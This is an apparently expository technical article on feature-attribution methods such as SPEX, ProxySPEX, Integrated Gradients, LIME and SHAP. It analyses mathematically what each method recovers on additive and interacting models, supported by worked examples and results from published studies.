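Each group $T$ has a Fourier coefficient $F(T)$, which is added if an even number of the group's words remain and subtracted otherwise. The largest group with a non-zero coefficient has as many words as the largest component, so both ways of writing the function give the same order. Kang and colleagues search for Fourier coefficients because these are less sensitive to noise than the components. Converting them into the component of a group of seven words multiplies any error by $2^7=128$, the same difficulty as with the checkerboard.

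The algorithm first generates 256 related masks from a random pattern, queries the model on each, and transforms the 256 outputs. Each resulting number is a sum of the coefficients of many groups. If few coefficients are large, most of these sums contain at most one large coefficient. To identify the group it belongs to, the algorithm flips a chosen set of words in all the masks, from kept to removed or the reverse, and queries the model again. A flip reverses a coefficient's sign if it changes an odd number of the words in that coefficient's group. After enough flips, the sequence of signs identifies the group. An error-correcting code determines which words to flip, so the algorithm can still identify the group when smaller coefficients have corrupted some of the signs. The algorithm then subtracts the coefficients it has found and repeats the search, using three random patterns in all.

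The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The main experiments used 31,488 queries for an input of 100 words and 43,008 for one of 1,500. The method assumes that few coefficients are large and that their groups are small. The decoder succeeds if the size of the group plus the number of corrupted signs is at most five. Kang and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis of the whole algorithm to future work and warn that the algorithm can fail when the interactions are not sparse.

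SPEX was tested on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and on two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA, with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Each explanation was scored on how well it predicted the model's output on 10,000 random masks. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than always predicting the average.

| Input | Coefficients found | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
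|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 209 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

The comparison is unfair to SHAP, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, because Shapley values have to add up to the output for the full text and are not meant to predict outputs for texts with half their words removed. LIME is a fairer comparison, and SPEX outperforms it, but by less on long inputs. For the longest reviews, SPEX found fewer than a tenth as many coefficients as there were words and left 29% of the variation unexplained.

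Tens of thousands of queries per explanation are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number about tenfold by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If "never fails to impress" matters as a group, smaller groups such as "never fails" should matter too. They tested this on 20 inputs each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For each group with one of the largest coefficients, they left out one feature at a time and checked whether the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, it was in more than 80% of cases. They ran the check on functions that SPEX had learned, so it covers only interactions that SPEX can find.

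Gradient-boosted trees are good at learning hierarchical functions. ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks (4,096 to 16,384 for a 256-word text) and trains boosted trees to predict the outputs. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to preserve the fit's accuracy. Across four datasets, the result predicted the model's outputs roughly 15 to 25% better than a sparse linear model, which stopped improving as the number of queries grew.

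Boosted trees do poorly on functions where large groups of features interact but the subsets of those groups have no effect of their own, as Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations. The checkerboard is the extreme case. No single split changes the average output, so the first split doesn't improve the fit of a tree built one split at a time.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) presents a successor, ProxySHAP, which also fits boosted trees but computes the desired interaction index directly from them. This avoids the conversion from Fourier coefficients, which can take a great deal of computation. The explanation still depends on how well the trees approximate the model.

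### Low order or good approximation

None of these methods shows that a trained model has low order. SPEX cannot find groups much larger than five, and ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients, so the absence of large groups from their output is partly a product of their design. More direct evidence comes from a baseline in the experiments of Kang and colleagues, which fits all groups up to a given size. On short inputs, its scores were:

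| Largest group allowed | Reviews, 8–15 words | HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

For short reviews, pairs and triples of words explain almost all the variation that single words don't, but for the questions, groups of up to four sentences still leave 16% of the variation unexplained, which suggests that larger groups matter. How well a low-order function approximates a model evidently depends on the task.

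Even a nearly perfect score would not show that a model's interactions are low-order. Suppose a model reads a twenty-word review and returns 1 if the first word is present, plus another 1 if all twenty words are present. Only about one in a million masks keeps all the words, so an additive function predicts the output on random masks with a score above 0.99999. But on the full review, which is the input being explained, half of the output comes from an interaction among all twenty words. The Shapley values are 1.05 for the first word and 0.05 for each of the others, although removing any one of the others from the full review would lower the output by 1.

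The models in these experiments may well contain nothing so extreme. But an average over random masks can't rule it out, and the recovery theorems require that no larger interactions exist at the explained point. Anyone who needs exact recovery has to limit the interaction order when building the model, for example by choosing a GAM or trees that test few features on each path.

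## Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LIME on additive functions

Let $f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$ be an additive function, that is, a model without interactions. Interventional SHAP returns each component minus its average. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LIME return other quantities, and of these three only Integrated Gradients recovers the components.

### Slopes and differences

Differentiating $f$ with respect to $x_j$ removes every component except $f_j$, so the gradient attribution for feature $j$ is the slope $f_j'(x_j)$. This slope depends only on $x_j$, so plotting it against $x_j$ for many cases gives a single curve, but that curve shows $f_j'$ rather than $f_j$ itself.

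Some software uses Gradient × Input, which multiplies the slope by the feature's value to get a number in the units of the output. This is exact for a linear component $w_jx_j$. For a component $x_j^k$ it returns $k\,x_j^k$, which is twice the component when $k=2$ and three times when $k=3$.

Integrated Gradients averages the slopes between a baseline $x'$ and $x$. For an additive function, the average involves only the component's own slopes, and the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

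$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x)=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1 f_j'\big(x'_j+\alpha(x_j-x'_j)\big)\,d\alpha=f_j(x_j)-f_j(x'_j).$$

This recovers $f_j$ up to the additive constant $-f_j(x'_j)$. If we draw the baselines from the data and average the attributions, the constant becomes $-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$, and the averages equal the interventional SHAP values.

The formula requires that the change in each component equal the integral of its slope, which holds for smooth curves and for continuous curves made of straight pieces. A kink in $f_j$ does not affect the attribution. The path from the baseline either crosses the kink at one point, which does not change the integral, or stays at the kink throughout, in which case $x_j$ equals $x'_j$ and the attribution is zero.

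### Three properties that force recovery

Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree on additive functions because they share three properties, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. Their attributions are complete relative to a fixed baseline, are zero for any feature that never affects the output, and are linear in the model, meaning that a feature's attribution for the sum of two functions is the sum of its attributions for each.

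If a function $f_j$ depends only on $x_j$, every other feature gets zero, so completeness gives feature $j$ the whole difference $f_j(x_j)-f_j(x'_j)$. An additive function is a sum of such functions, and linearity means we can add their attributions. Any method with all three properties therefore recovers every additive function, however it handles interactions.

The argument also shows which property other methods lack. The gradient is linear and assigns zero to unused features, but it is not complete. Observational SHAP is linear and complete, but it can assign nonzero attributions to unused features when features are dependent.

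Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness and the rule for unused features too restrictive. They show that, for twice differentiable functions, any method with the three properties returns the slope times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. They conclude that such methods behave much like Gradient × Input. Their bound on the remainder grows with the curvature of $f$, so the resemblance is close only for nearly linear functions. For $x_2^2$ at $x_2=0.5$ with baseline zero, slope times distance is 0.5 and the attribution is 0.25, so the remainder of $-0.25$ is as large in magnitude as the attribution.

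### What happens at a jump

The step-and-square function $\mathbf{1}[x_1>0.5]+x_2^2$ violates the smoothness condition. From the baseline at the origin to $(0.6,\,0.5)$, the output rises from 0 to 1.25. Integrated Gradients should attribute 1 to $x_1$, for the step, and 0.25 to $x_2$. But the step's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so a program that averages gradients attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 0.25 to $x_2$. Completeness therefore fails by 1, the height of the jump.

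Decision trees consist entirely of jumps, so this computation would give every feature of a tree ensemble zero.

One repair replaces the step with a steep sigmoid,

$$s_k(x_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x_1-0.5)}},$$

which rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 around $x_1=0.5$. The attribution to $x_1$ is then $s_k(0.6)-s_k(0)$. This is 0.72 for $k=10$ and 0.99995 for $k=100$.

A steeper curve follows the step more closely but makes the integral harder to compute, because the slope is concentrated in a narrow interval. With $k=100$, averaging the slope at 20 evenly spaced points on the path gives 1.02. With $k=1000$, the same 20 points almost miss the rise and give 0.20, while averaging over 200 points gives 1.02 again.

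For an additive function, we can avoid derivatives by subtracting the output with $x_j$ set to its baseline value from the output at $x$. The result is $f_j(x_j)-f_j(x'_j)$, even if $f_j$ has jumps.

### How tabular LIME samples and weights points

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses LIME's default software for tables of numbers. The software divides each feature into $p$ bins (four by default) that hold equal shares of the training data, and records the mean and spread of the data in each bin. To create a new point, it picks a bin uniformly at random for each feature, independently of the others, then draws a value from a normal distribution with that bin's mean and spread, cut off at the bin's edges. It creates 5,000 points by default. Because this sampling ignores correlations between features, LIME evaluates the model on unrealistic combinations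 of features, as interventional SHAP does.

The regression uses only the zeros and ones that mark which bins a point shares with $x$. The weight of a point is

$$\pi=e^{-m/(2\nu^2)},$$

where $m$ is the number of features in a different bin and $\nu$ is the bandwidth. A value just across the edge of a bin therefore counts as no closer than one at the far end of the range. The default is $\nu^2=0.75\,d$, so a point that shares no bin with $x$ still has weight $e^{-2/3}\approx0.51$, for any number of features. The default explanation is therefore only weakly local.

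### LIME's coefficient as a contrast between bins

Each feature in a different bin multiplies the weight by the same factor, so the features remain independent after weighting. In a regression on independent zero-one variables, the coefficient of a variable is the average output where it is one minus the average output where it is zero. When $f$ is additive, the components of the other features have the same average in both cases and cancel. This leaves

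$$\beta_j=m_{j,b^*}-\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b\neq b^*}m_{j,b},$$

where $m_{j,b}$ is the average of $f_j$ over the points that LIME draws in bin $b$, and $b^*$ is the bin that contains $x_j$.

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, as the number of points grows, the coefficients approach a closed form, which simplifies to this contrast for additive functions. Their proof assumes a bounded function and a regression without a penalty. The software adds a small penalty, but it makes practically no difference at the default settings.

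If $\bar m_j$ is the average of $f_j$ over all bins, we can rewrite the contrast as

$$\beta_j=\frac{p}{p-1}\,\big(m_{j,b^*}-\bar m_j\big).$$

The bins hold equal shares of the data, so $\bar m_j$ is close to the component's average. With four bins, the LIME coefficient is therefore about $4/3$ times the average SHAP value of the cases in the same bin. With more and narrower bins, the coefficient approaches the SHAP value wherever the component is continuous. The estimate also becomes noisier, because only one in every $p$ points falls into the bin of $x_j$.

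With the default bins, LIME does not recover the components. Its coefficients for one feature take at most four values, so a plot of them against the feature is a step function whatever the shape of the component. LIME averages the component over each bin, which hides any rise and fall within the bin. A component that repeats the same wave in every bin gets a coefficient of zero, even if it accounts for most of the variation in the output.

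LIME is not complete either. For an additive function, its simple model predicts the sum of the bin averages $m_{j,b^*}$ at $x$, which usually differs from $f(x)$. The general reason, given by Garreau and von Luxburg, is that all points in the same grid cell receive the same explanation, up to sampling noise, while $f$ usually varies within the cell.

If a model ignores a feature, LIME gives that feature a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, even when the other features interact. LIME draws the features independently, so the model's average output is the same whether or not the ignored feature falls in the same bin as in $x$. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a kernel regression that left out the last six features of wine-quality data. With 5,000 points and four bins, sampling noise typically gives an unused feature a coefficient of up to about 3% of the output's standard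 deviation.

The contrast does not depend on the bandwidth $\nu$, because all the other bins have equal weight within the group of points whose feature $j$ lies in another bin. The bandwidth does matter when features interact. For $f=x_1x_2$ with both features uniform on $[-1,1]$, the coefficient of $x_1$ at $(0.9,\,0.9)$ is 0.07 at the default bandwidth and 0.46 at $\nu=0.5$, compared with a SHAP value of 0.405. Garreau and von Luxburg found that a LIME coefficient for a kernel regression on the wine data changed sign as they varied the bandwidth. If varying the bandwidth changes a coefficient by more than sampling noise and the penalty can explain, the model is not additive.

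### Settings that hide a feature

The earlier result that some bandwidths hide a feature of a linear function comes from the first paper by Garreau and von Luxburg, which studied a variant of LIME. This variant draws each feature from a single normal distribution with mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma^2$ and weights points by their actual distance from $x$. The factor that relates a feature's slope to its coefficient then differs between features. In one experiment with $f=10x_1-10x_2$ and eight unused features, the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ were about 11.4 and $-4.1$, although the two slopes have the same size.

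The factor depends on where the points lie after weighting. The values of feature $j$ then follow a normal distribution centred at

$$\tilde\mu_j=\frac{\nu^2\mu_j+\sigma^2x_j}{\nu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

A small bandwidth puts this centre near $x_j$, and a large one puts it near the mean $\mu_j$. If the centre coincides with the midpoint of the bin, the points inside the bin and the points outside it have the same average. The factor is then zero. With $q_-$ and $q_+$ for the edges of the bin, this happens at

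$$\nu^2=\sigma^2\,\frac{2x_j-q_--q_+}{q_-+q_+-2\mu_j},$$

provided the right-hand side is positive, which means that the midpoint lies between $x_j$ and $\mu_j$.

For example, a standard normal feature with $x_j=0.5$ falls in the bin from 0 to 0.674, and its coefficient vanishes at $\nu\approx0.69$. At smaller bandwidths, the centre lies above the midpoint and the coefficient has the opposite sign to the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect with $f=10x_1-10x_2$, where reducing $\nu$ from 1 to 0.53 removed $x_2$ from the explanation but not $x_1$.

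The default software does not have this fault, because its bandwidth does not affect explanations of additive functions. But a feature the function uses can still get a coefficient near zero because of the number of bins. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear function of ten features, each uniform on $[-10,10]$, at a point near the middle of every range. The coefficients were clearly non-zero with four bins but all close to zero with five.

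The contrast formula explains the difference. With five bins, the bin averages of a feature are $-8$, $-4$, 0, 4 and 8, so the middle bin's average equals the average of the others. With four bins, the averages are $-7.5$, $-2.5$, 2.5 and 7.5. A feature with slope 1 then gets $+3.33$ if its value is just above zero and $-3.33$ if it is just below.

Garreau and von Luxburg object that the choice of bins should not remove a meaningful feature from the explanation. A zero at the exact centre is reasonable, since SHAP also gives zero to a linear feature at its average. But five-bin LIME gives zero to every feature value between $-2$ and 2, where SHAP values range from $-2$ to 2. Four-bin LIME gives feature values of 0.1 and $-0.1$ very different coefficients, although the model's outputs for them are nearly the same.

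### All the methods on one function

The table shows each method's attributions for the step-and-square function at $(0.6,\,0.5)$, with both features independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. The baseline is the origin, and LIME uses four bins.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | slope at the point |
| Gradient × Input | 0 | 0.5 | slope times value |
| Integrated Gradients, computed from gradients | 0 | 0.25 | change since the baseline, without the jump |
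| Integrated Gradients, with a steep sigmoid | 1 | 0.25 | change since the baseline |
| Interventional SHAP | 0.5 | −0.083 | component minus its average |
| LIME | 0.667 | −0.25 | average on own bin minus average on other bins |

For LIME, the step equals 1 on two of the four bins. Since $x_1$ lies in one of these, its coefficient is $1-\tfrac13=0.667$. The value $x_2=0.5$ lies on the edge between two bins, and the table uses the lower one. Just above 0.5, the coefficient of $x_2$ would be $+0.083$ instead of $-0.25$, although the square barely changes.

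In the first three rows, $x_1$ appears not to matter, while in the last three it gets the larger attribution. The gradient and Gradient × Input correctly describe the slope. Only the third row is an error, because its method is meant to measure the total change and misses most of it.

### Tests on models with known contributions

The distinction between a wrong answer and an answer to a different question also matters when researchers score attribution methods. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested several methods on models whose terms they could read directly. They generated 2,000 random formulas with up to 1,024 features and drew each feature's values independently and uniformly from $[-1,1]$. They also trained GAMs and neural networks with a known additive structure on real data. Many of these models included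 interactions.

An explanation with one number per feature has no separate number for an interaction between features. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore grouped features that shared a term and compared each group's total attribution with the sum of its true terms. They measured the error by cosine distance, which is 0 if one list of sums is a positive multiple of the other and 1 if the two are orthogonal.

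| Data | Model | Partial dependence | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Observational SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices | neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO (credit) | GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.003 | – |
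| FICO (credit) | neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.001 | – |
| MNIST (digits) | convolutional network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

Partial dependence gives a feature the average output when only that feature is fixed. Carmichael and Scheirer got the observational values from the shapr package, which they did not use for data with categorical features.

Kernel SHAP's near-zero errors agree with the recovery theorem, but Carmichael and Scheirer added the true component averages back to the SHAP values before scoring them. Without this adjustment, even exact SHAP values would have looked wrong. For the step-and-square function at $(0.6,\,0.5)$, for example, the true terms are 1 and 0.25, while the SHAP values are 0.5 and $-0.083$, which gives a cosine distance of 0.08.

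Carmichael and Scheirer describe no such adjustment for partial dependence. For an additive function, partial dependence returns $f_j(x_j)$ plus the averages of all the other components, so its curve has the right shape but is shifted by a constant. Nearly all the terms in the Boston models involved a single feature, so the error of 0.340 on the Boston GAM probably comes more from this shift than from failing to recover the curves' shapes.

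LIME's errors have a similar explanation. Carmichael and Scheirer ran LIME without bins, so the contrast formula does not apply, and they multiplied each coefficient, which is a slope, by the feature's value. This product equals the component only if the component is a straight line through the origin. For x², even a perfect slope estimate of 2x would give 2x², twice the right answer. The experiment cannot separate this mismatch from errors in LIME's estimates.

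On the random formulas, the errors of all methods grew with the number of features and with the number and size of interactions. Kernel SHAP's errors must come from estimation, at least where the terms have finite averages. Shapley values divide each interaction among its own members, so their sum over a group of interacting features equals the group's total minus its average. Exact Shapley values would therefore have zero error in this test, with or without interactions. But Kernel SHAP samples groups of features, and in these experiments it also replaced the data with 100 cluster centres.

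The features in the random formulas are independent, so the exact observational and interventional SHAP values are equal. Yet shapr, which estimates the observational values, was much less accurate than Kernel SHAP, which suggests that the error comes from estimating the conditional distribution. In the Boston data, the features are correlated, so the two kinds of values also differ in what they measure.

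Each method's average over the random formulas covers a different set of models, because some methods often failed to produce an explanation. Kernel SHAP produced one for 91% of the formulas, partial dependence for 82%, observational SHAP for 40% and LIME for 39%. LIME seemed to improve with more features only because its average left out the harder formulas, on which it had failed.

Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with "a nuanced 'no'", and argue that methods which fail on additive models should not be expected to work on less transparent ones. That inference is reasonable when the failures are estimation errors, which tend to grow with complexity, but not when they come from comparing a slope with a height, because that mismatch would be the same even if every estimate were perfect.

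A poor attribution method can also get a high score. Taimeskhanov and Garreau examine recall, which is the share of the features used by a model that receive attributions above a threshold in size. Their result for linear models implies that a method can reach perfect recall by giving every feature, including those the model ignores, the same large attribution.

### Attributions built from indicator functions

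Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose choosing the quantity first. Their building blocks are indicator functions, which equal 1 inside a rectangular region $R$ and 0 outside. A sum of many small blocks can approximate any continuous function on $[0,1]^d$. So if an attribution is linear and changes only slightly when the model's outputs change slightly, its values on the blocks determine its values on every continuous function.

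For two features and the region $a<x_1\le b$, $c<x_2\le d$, they suggest giving feature 1 the length $d-c$ if $x_1$ lies between $a$ and $b$, and zero otherwise. Summing over smaller and smaller blocks then gives feature 1

$$\int_0^1 f(x_1,y)\,dy,$$

which is partial dependence for uniform data. Other choices lead to other methods. The last column shows the results for the step-and-square function at $(0.6,\,0.5)$.

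| What feature $j$ gets for the region $R$ | Resulting attribution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| share of the data in $R$ after setting feature $j$ to $x_j$ everywhere | partial dependence | 1.333, 0.75 |
| share of the cases with $X_j=x_j$ that lie in $R$ | average output among those cases | 1.333, 0.75 |
| 1 if $x$ lies in $R$, minus 1 if $x$ with $x_j$ set to its baseline lies in $R$ | change since the baseline | 1, 0.25 |
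| twice the length of $R$ along axis $j$, with all other features at zero | weight $w_j$ if $f$ is linear without an intercept | 1, 0.667 |

Taimeskhanov and Garreau give all of these except the change since the baseline, which fits the same scheme. The rule for linear weights does not depend on $x$. It works for linear functions, but for the square it gives 0.667, which is neither the slope nor the height at 0.5.

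The elementary choice determines whether a method recovers additive functions. We only need to check strips, which are regions that restrict a single feature, because a one-feature function is a limit of sums of strips. For a strip in feature $j$, the attribution to $j$ must be exactly 1 higher when $x_j$ is inside the strip than when it is outside. For a strip in any other feature, the attribution to $j$ must not depend on $x$.

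Partial dependence and the change from the baseline pass both tests. The average among cases with the same $x_j$ fails the second test if features are dependent, because $x_j$ then helps predict whether another feature lies in its strip. LIME fails the first test because it gives all values in a bin the same attribution.

Partial dependence recovers additive functions even though it is not complete and gives credit to unused features. For a strip from $a$ to $b$ in feature 1, the rule for two features gives feature 2 credit of $b-a$, although feature 2 has no effect. Completeness and giving no credit to unused features are therefore not necessary for recovery, though they are sufficient when combined with linearity.

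Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider their first rule natural because a side that covers most of a feature's range barely restricts that feature, so most of the credit goes to the other one. But a region that restricts two features is an interaction, so choosing any such rule means choosing how to divide interactions. Different rules can give the same result on every strip and still divide interactions differently.

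The framework does not cover gradients. Adding the ripple $0.001\sin(1000\,x_1)$ to a model changes its output by at most 0.001, but can change its slope in $x_1$ by up to 1.

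## Which parts of the model an attribution depends on

Unlike gradients, SHAP values barely change if we add a tiny ripple to the model. This fits Bordt and von Luxburg's conclusion that Shapley values depend on the coordinates of the explained point and not on its local neighbourhood. They infer that Shapley values are unrelated to the gradient and do not approximate the function locally.

SHAP is usually called a local explanation, but "local" has two meanings. An explanation can be local because it concerns the prediction at a single point, or because it depends only on the model's behaviour near that point. The gradient is local in both senses. Interventional SHAP concerns a single point, but most of the model outputs used to compute it can come from inputs far from that point.

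### The inputs behind a SHAP value

Interventional SHAP computes the attributions at $x$ from average outputs $v(S)$, one for each set $S$ of features fixed at their values in $x$. The average for the empty set is the mean of $f$, and every other average uses only points that share at least one coordinate with $x$. The SHAP values at $x$ therefore depend only on that mean and on the outputs at those points, as Günther and colleagues note in a proof.

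With two features, those points form a cross, made up of the vertical and the horizontal line through $x$. The SHAP value of the first feature is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\Big[\big(v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)\big)+\big(f(x)-v(\{2\})\big)\Big],$$

where $v(\{1\})$ is the average output on the line with $x_1$ fixed and $v(\{2\})$ the average on the line with $x_2$ fixed. Both lines run across the whole range of the data. The gradient, by contrast, depends only on $f$ in a ball around $x$, and the ball can be arbitrarily small. Integrated Gradients lies between the two, since it depends on $f$ along the line from the baseline to $x$.

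Software that uses a finite background sample evaluates the model on hybrids, which take some features from $x$ and the rest from a background case. With ten features and 100 background cases, there are at most 102,301 inputs, including $x$ and the background cases. If the features are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, only about 22 of the inputs other than $x$ lie within 0.01 of $x$ in every coordinate.

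### One change nearby and one far away

For the step-and-square function $\mathbf{1}[x_1>0.5]+x_2^2$, with independent features uniform on $[0,1]$, the slope in $x_1$ at $(0.6,\,0.5)$ is 0, but the SHAP value of $x_1$ is 0.5.

We first add the wave $0.001\sin(10000(x_1-0.6))$, whose slope at 0.6 is $0.001\times10000=10$. The SHAP value is the component's height at $x_1$ minus its average height. The wave changes each of these by at most 0.001, so it changes the SHAP value by at most 0.002 at any point. At 0.6 the SHAP value changes by less than a millionth, because the wave is zero there and its peaks and troughs nearly cancel in the average.

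If we remove the wave and instead add 1 to the output wherever $x_1$ lies in $[0,\,0.3]$, the function stays the same near $x_1 = 0.6$. But the component's average rises by 0.3, so the SHAP value falls by 0.3.

| Change to the function | Output at the point | Slope in $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| wave added | 1.25 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 1 added on $[0,\,0.3]$ | 1.25 | 0 | 0.2 |

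Someone who knew the function only near the point could not tell the first row from the third, so they could not work out the SHAP value. This problem does not arise for a linear function, because its slope is the same everywhere. For a smooth additive function, SHAP values still equal slopes accumulated between the data and $x$, as in Integrated Gradients with baselines drawn from the data. "Unrelated to the gradient" is therefore true only of the gradient at $x$.

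### A bound on the effect of nearby changes

The wave is a special case because it is so small. A similar result holds for larger changes if they are confined to a small region. Suppose we change $f$ by at most $M$, only at points within distance $r$ of $x$ in every coordinate, and leave $f(x)$ as it was. Then each interventional SHAP value at $x$ changes by at most

$$2M\max_j P\big(|X_j-x_j|\le r\big).$$

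To prove this, let $h$ be the new function minus the old one. Shapley values are linear in the model, so the change in $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of $h$, a weighted average of differences $v_h(S\cup\{i\})-v_h(S)$. If all features are fixed, $v_h$ equals $h(x)$, which is zero. Otherwise at least one feature $j$ is unfixed, and the filled-in input falls in the changed region only if $X_j$ lies within $r$ of $x_j$. So $|v_h(S)|$ is at most $M\,P(|X_j-x_j|\le r)$, and each difference is at most twice the largest such bound in absolute value. The change in $\phi_i$ is a weighted average of these differences, so it has the same bound.

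If each feature is uniform on $[0,1]$, $r=0.001$ and $M=1$, no SHAP value can change by more than 0.004, however the function varies inside the region. This holds even if the features depend on one another, because the proof uses only each feature's own distribution.

The size of the change has to stay limited as the region shrinks. A spike of height 1,000 and width 0.001 just beside 0.6 would raise the first component's average by 1 and lower the SHAP value by 1. This cannot happen if the model returns probabilities, because its outputs cannot change by more than 1.

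If many cases have exactly the value $x_j$, such as zero debt, the bound stays large even for tiny $r$, but the true effect still vanishes as $r$ shrinks. Since $h(x)=0$, a filled-in input matters only if it differs from $x$, so some unfixed feature $j$ must have a value close to $x_j$ but not equal to it. The probability of that tends to zero with $r$.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves a related bound for two models whose outputs lie between $-B$ and $B$. The bound uses a chosen region and the probability $Q$ that a filled-in input falls inside it. When a group of features is fixed, the two models' expected outputs differ by at most $Q$ times the models' largest difference inside the region, plus $2B(1-Q)$. If the models differ only close to $x$, we can choose the region that excludes those nearby points. The first term is then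 zero, and the second is small because filled-in inputs rarely fall close to $x$.

The same inequality explains why changes to a model far from the data can greatly affect its attributions. If two models agree on all realistic inputs but interventional SHAP mostly evaluates unrealistic ones, $Q$ is small and the bound allows almost any difference between their attributions. Lin and colleagues show that for the observational value function, only differences on the data's support affect the attributions. Observational SHAP is still not local in the second sense, because realistic inputs that share a coordinate with $x$ may lie far from it.

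*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise called ManifoldShap, which restricts interventional values to the region where the data lie. In its experiments, ManifoldShap was robust to changes to the model outside that region, while ordinary interventional values were not. According to the paper, this robustness makes the values less accurate as causal descriptions of the model.

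### Limits of the claim

The output at $x$ is part of the neighbourhood, and it affects SHAP values. Suppose the features are continuous and we raise the output at $x$ alone by 1. Only the average with all features fixed changes. It enters each Shapley value with weight $1/d$, so with ten features every attribution rises by 0.1. Moving a nearby jump in $f$ past $x$ also changes the attributions, because it changes $f(x)$.

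When features interact, a feature's attribution depends on the other coordinates of the explained point as well as its own. Attributions also depend on the data distribution and on the model's outputs at distant points.

The claim is also about a single explanation. SHAP values computed at a dense set of points around 0.6 would trace out the wave, including its slope of 10, because each explanation uses $f(x)$ at its own point. Lin and colleagues prove that the average outputs used to compute interventional SHAP change no faster with $x$ than the model does. Their bound for the observational version has an extra term for how quickly the conditional distribution changes. For jointly normal features, this term grows without limit as the correlation between two of them approaches 1. Interventional SHAP values can therefore be stable around $x$ even though distant outputs largely determine them.

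### Kernel SHAP as local function approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, seem to contradict Bordt and von Luxburg. They argue that eight popular methods, including Kernel SHAP, all approximate the model locally. In their framework, a method creates random altered copies of $x$ and chooses the simple model $g$ that best matches $f$ on them:

$$g^*=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Z}\,\ell(f,g,x,\xi).$$

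Here $\xi$ is the random alteration, $\ell$ measures the mismatch, and $G$ is the class of linear models. The distribution $Z$ of the alterations is what they call the neighbourhood. The methods differ in $Z$ and $\ell$:

| Method | Altered copies of $x$ | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $x$ plus normal noise that shrinks to zero | slopes |
| SmoothGrad, an average of gradients | $x$ plus normal noise of fixed size | slopes |
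| Integrated Gradients | $x$ multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| Kernel SHAP | $x$ with a random set of features masked | outputs |

For Kernel SHAP, $\xi$ is a list of zeros and ones, and each zero sets the corresponding feature of $x$ to zero. At $(0.6,\,0.5)$ the neighbourhood is the four points $(0,0)$, $(0.6,0)$, $(0,0.5)$ and $(0.6,0.5)$. The step-and-square function returns 0, 1, 0.25 and 1.25 at these points. The linear model $\xi_1+0.25\,\xi_2$ fits them exactly, so the attributions are 1 and 0.25. We could change $f$ everywhere else without affecting the attributions. With a background sample, Kernel SHAP replaces the masked features with values from the data instead of zeros.

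The weights depend only on how many features a copy keeps, so they don't make this neighbourhood any more local. With ten features, a copy that keeps one has the same weight as a copy that keeps nine, and each has 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. Multiplying all of $x$'s coordinates by 1,000 would move the copies much farther away without changing any weight.

Kernel SHAP is therefore a function approximation, but not an approximation of $f$ near $x$. Its linear model takes the mask $\xi$ as input, while $f$ takes the masked copy. Han and colleagues require both models to have the same inputs, and say that LIME's use of a binary model for continuous features "is not true function approximation". By that standard, Kernel SHAP is not true function approximation for continuous features either.

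Han and colleagues also define recovery differently from Bordt and von Luxburg. For them, a method recovers a linear model if it returns the weights $w_i$. With zero as the baseline, Kernel SHAP returns $w_ix_i$, which they count as a failure. Bordt and von Luxburg would count it as a success because $w_ix_i$ is the component's value. Han and colleagues confirmed that the methods differ in this way on a linear regression that predicted countries' life expectancy from 20 features. For 100 test points, gradients and SmoothGrad returned the weights, while Kernel SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients came closer to the weights times the inputs.

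On this basis, Han and colleagues recommend gradients and SmoothGrad for continuous features. Their advice is sensible for someone who wants slopes, but a test on linear models, which have no jumps, cannot show that gradients miss them.

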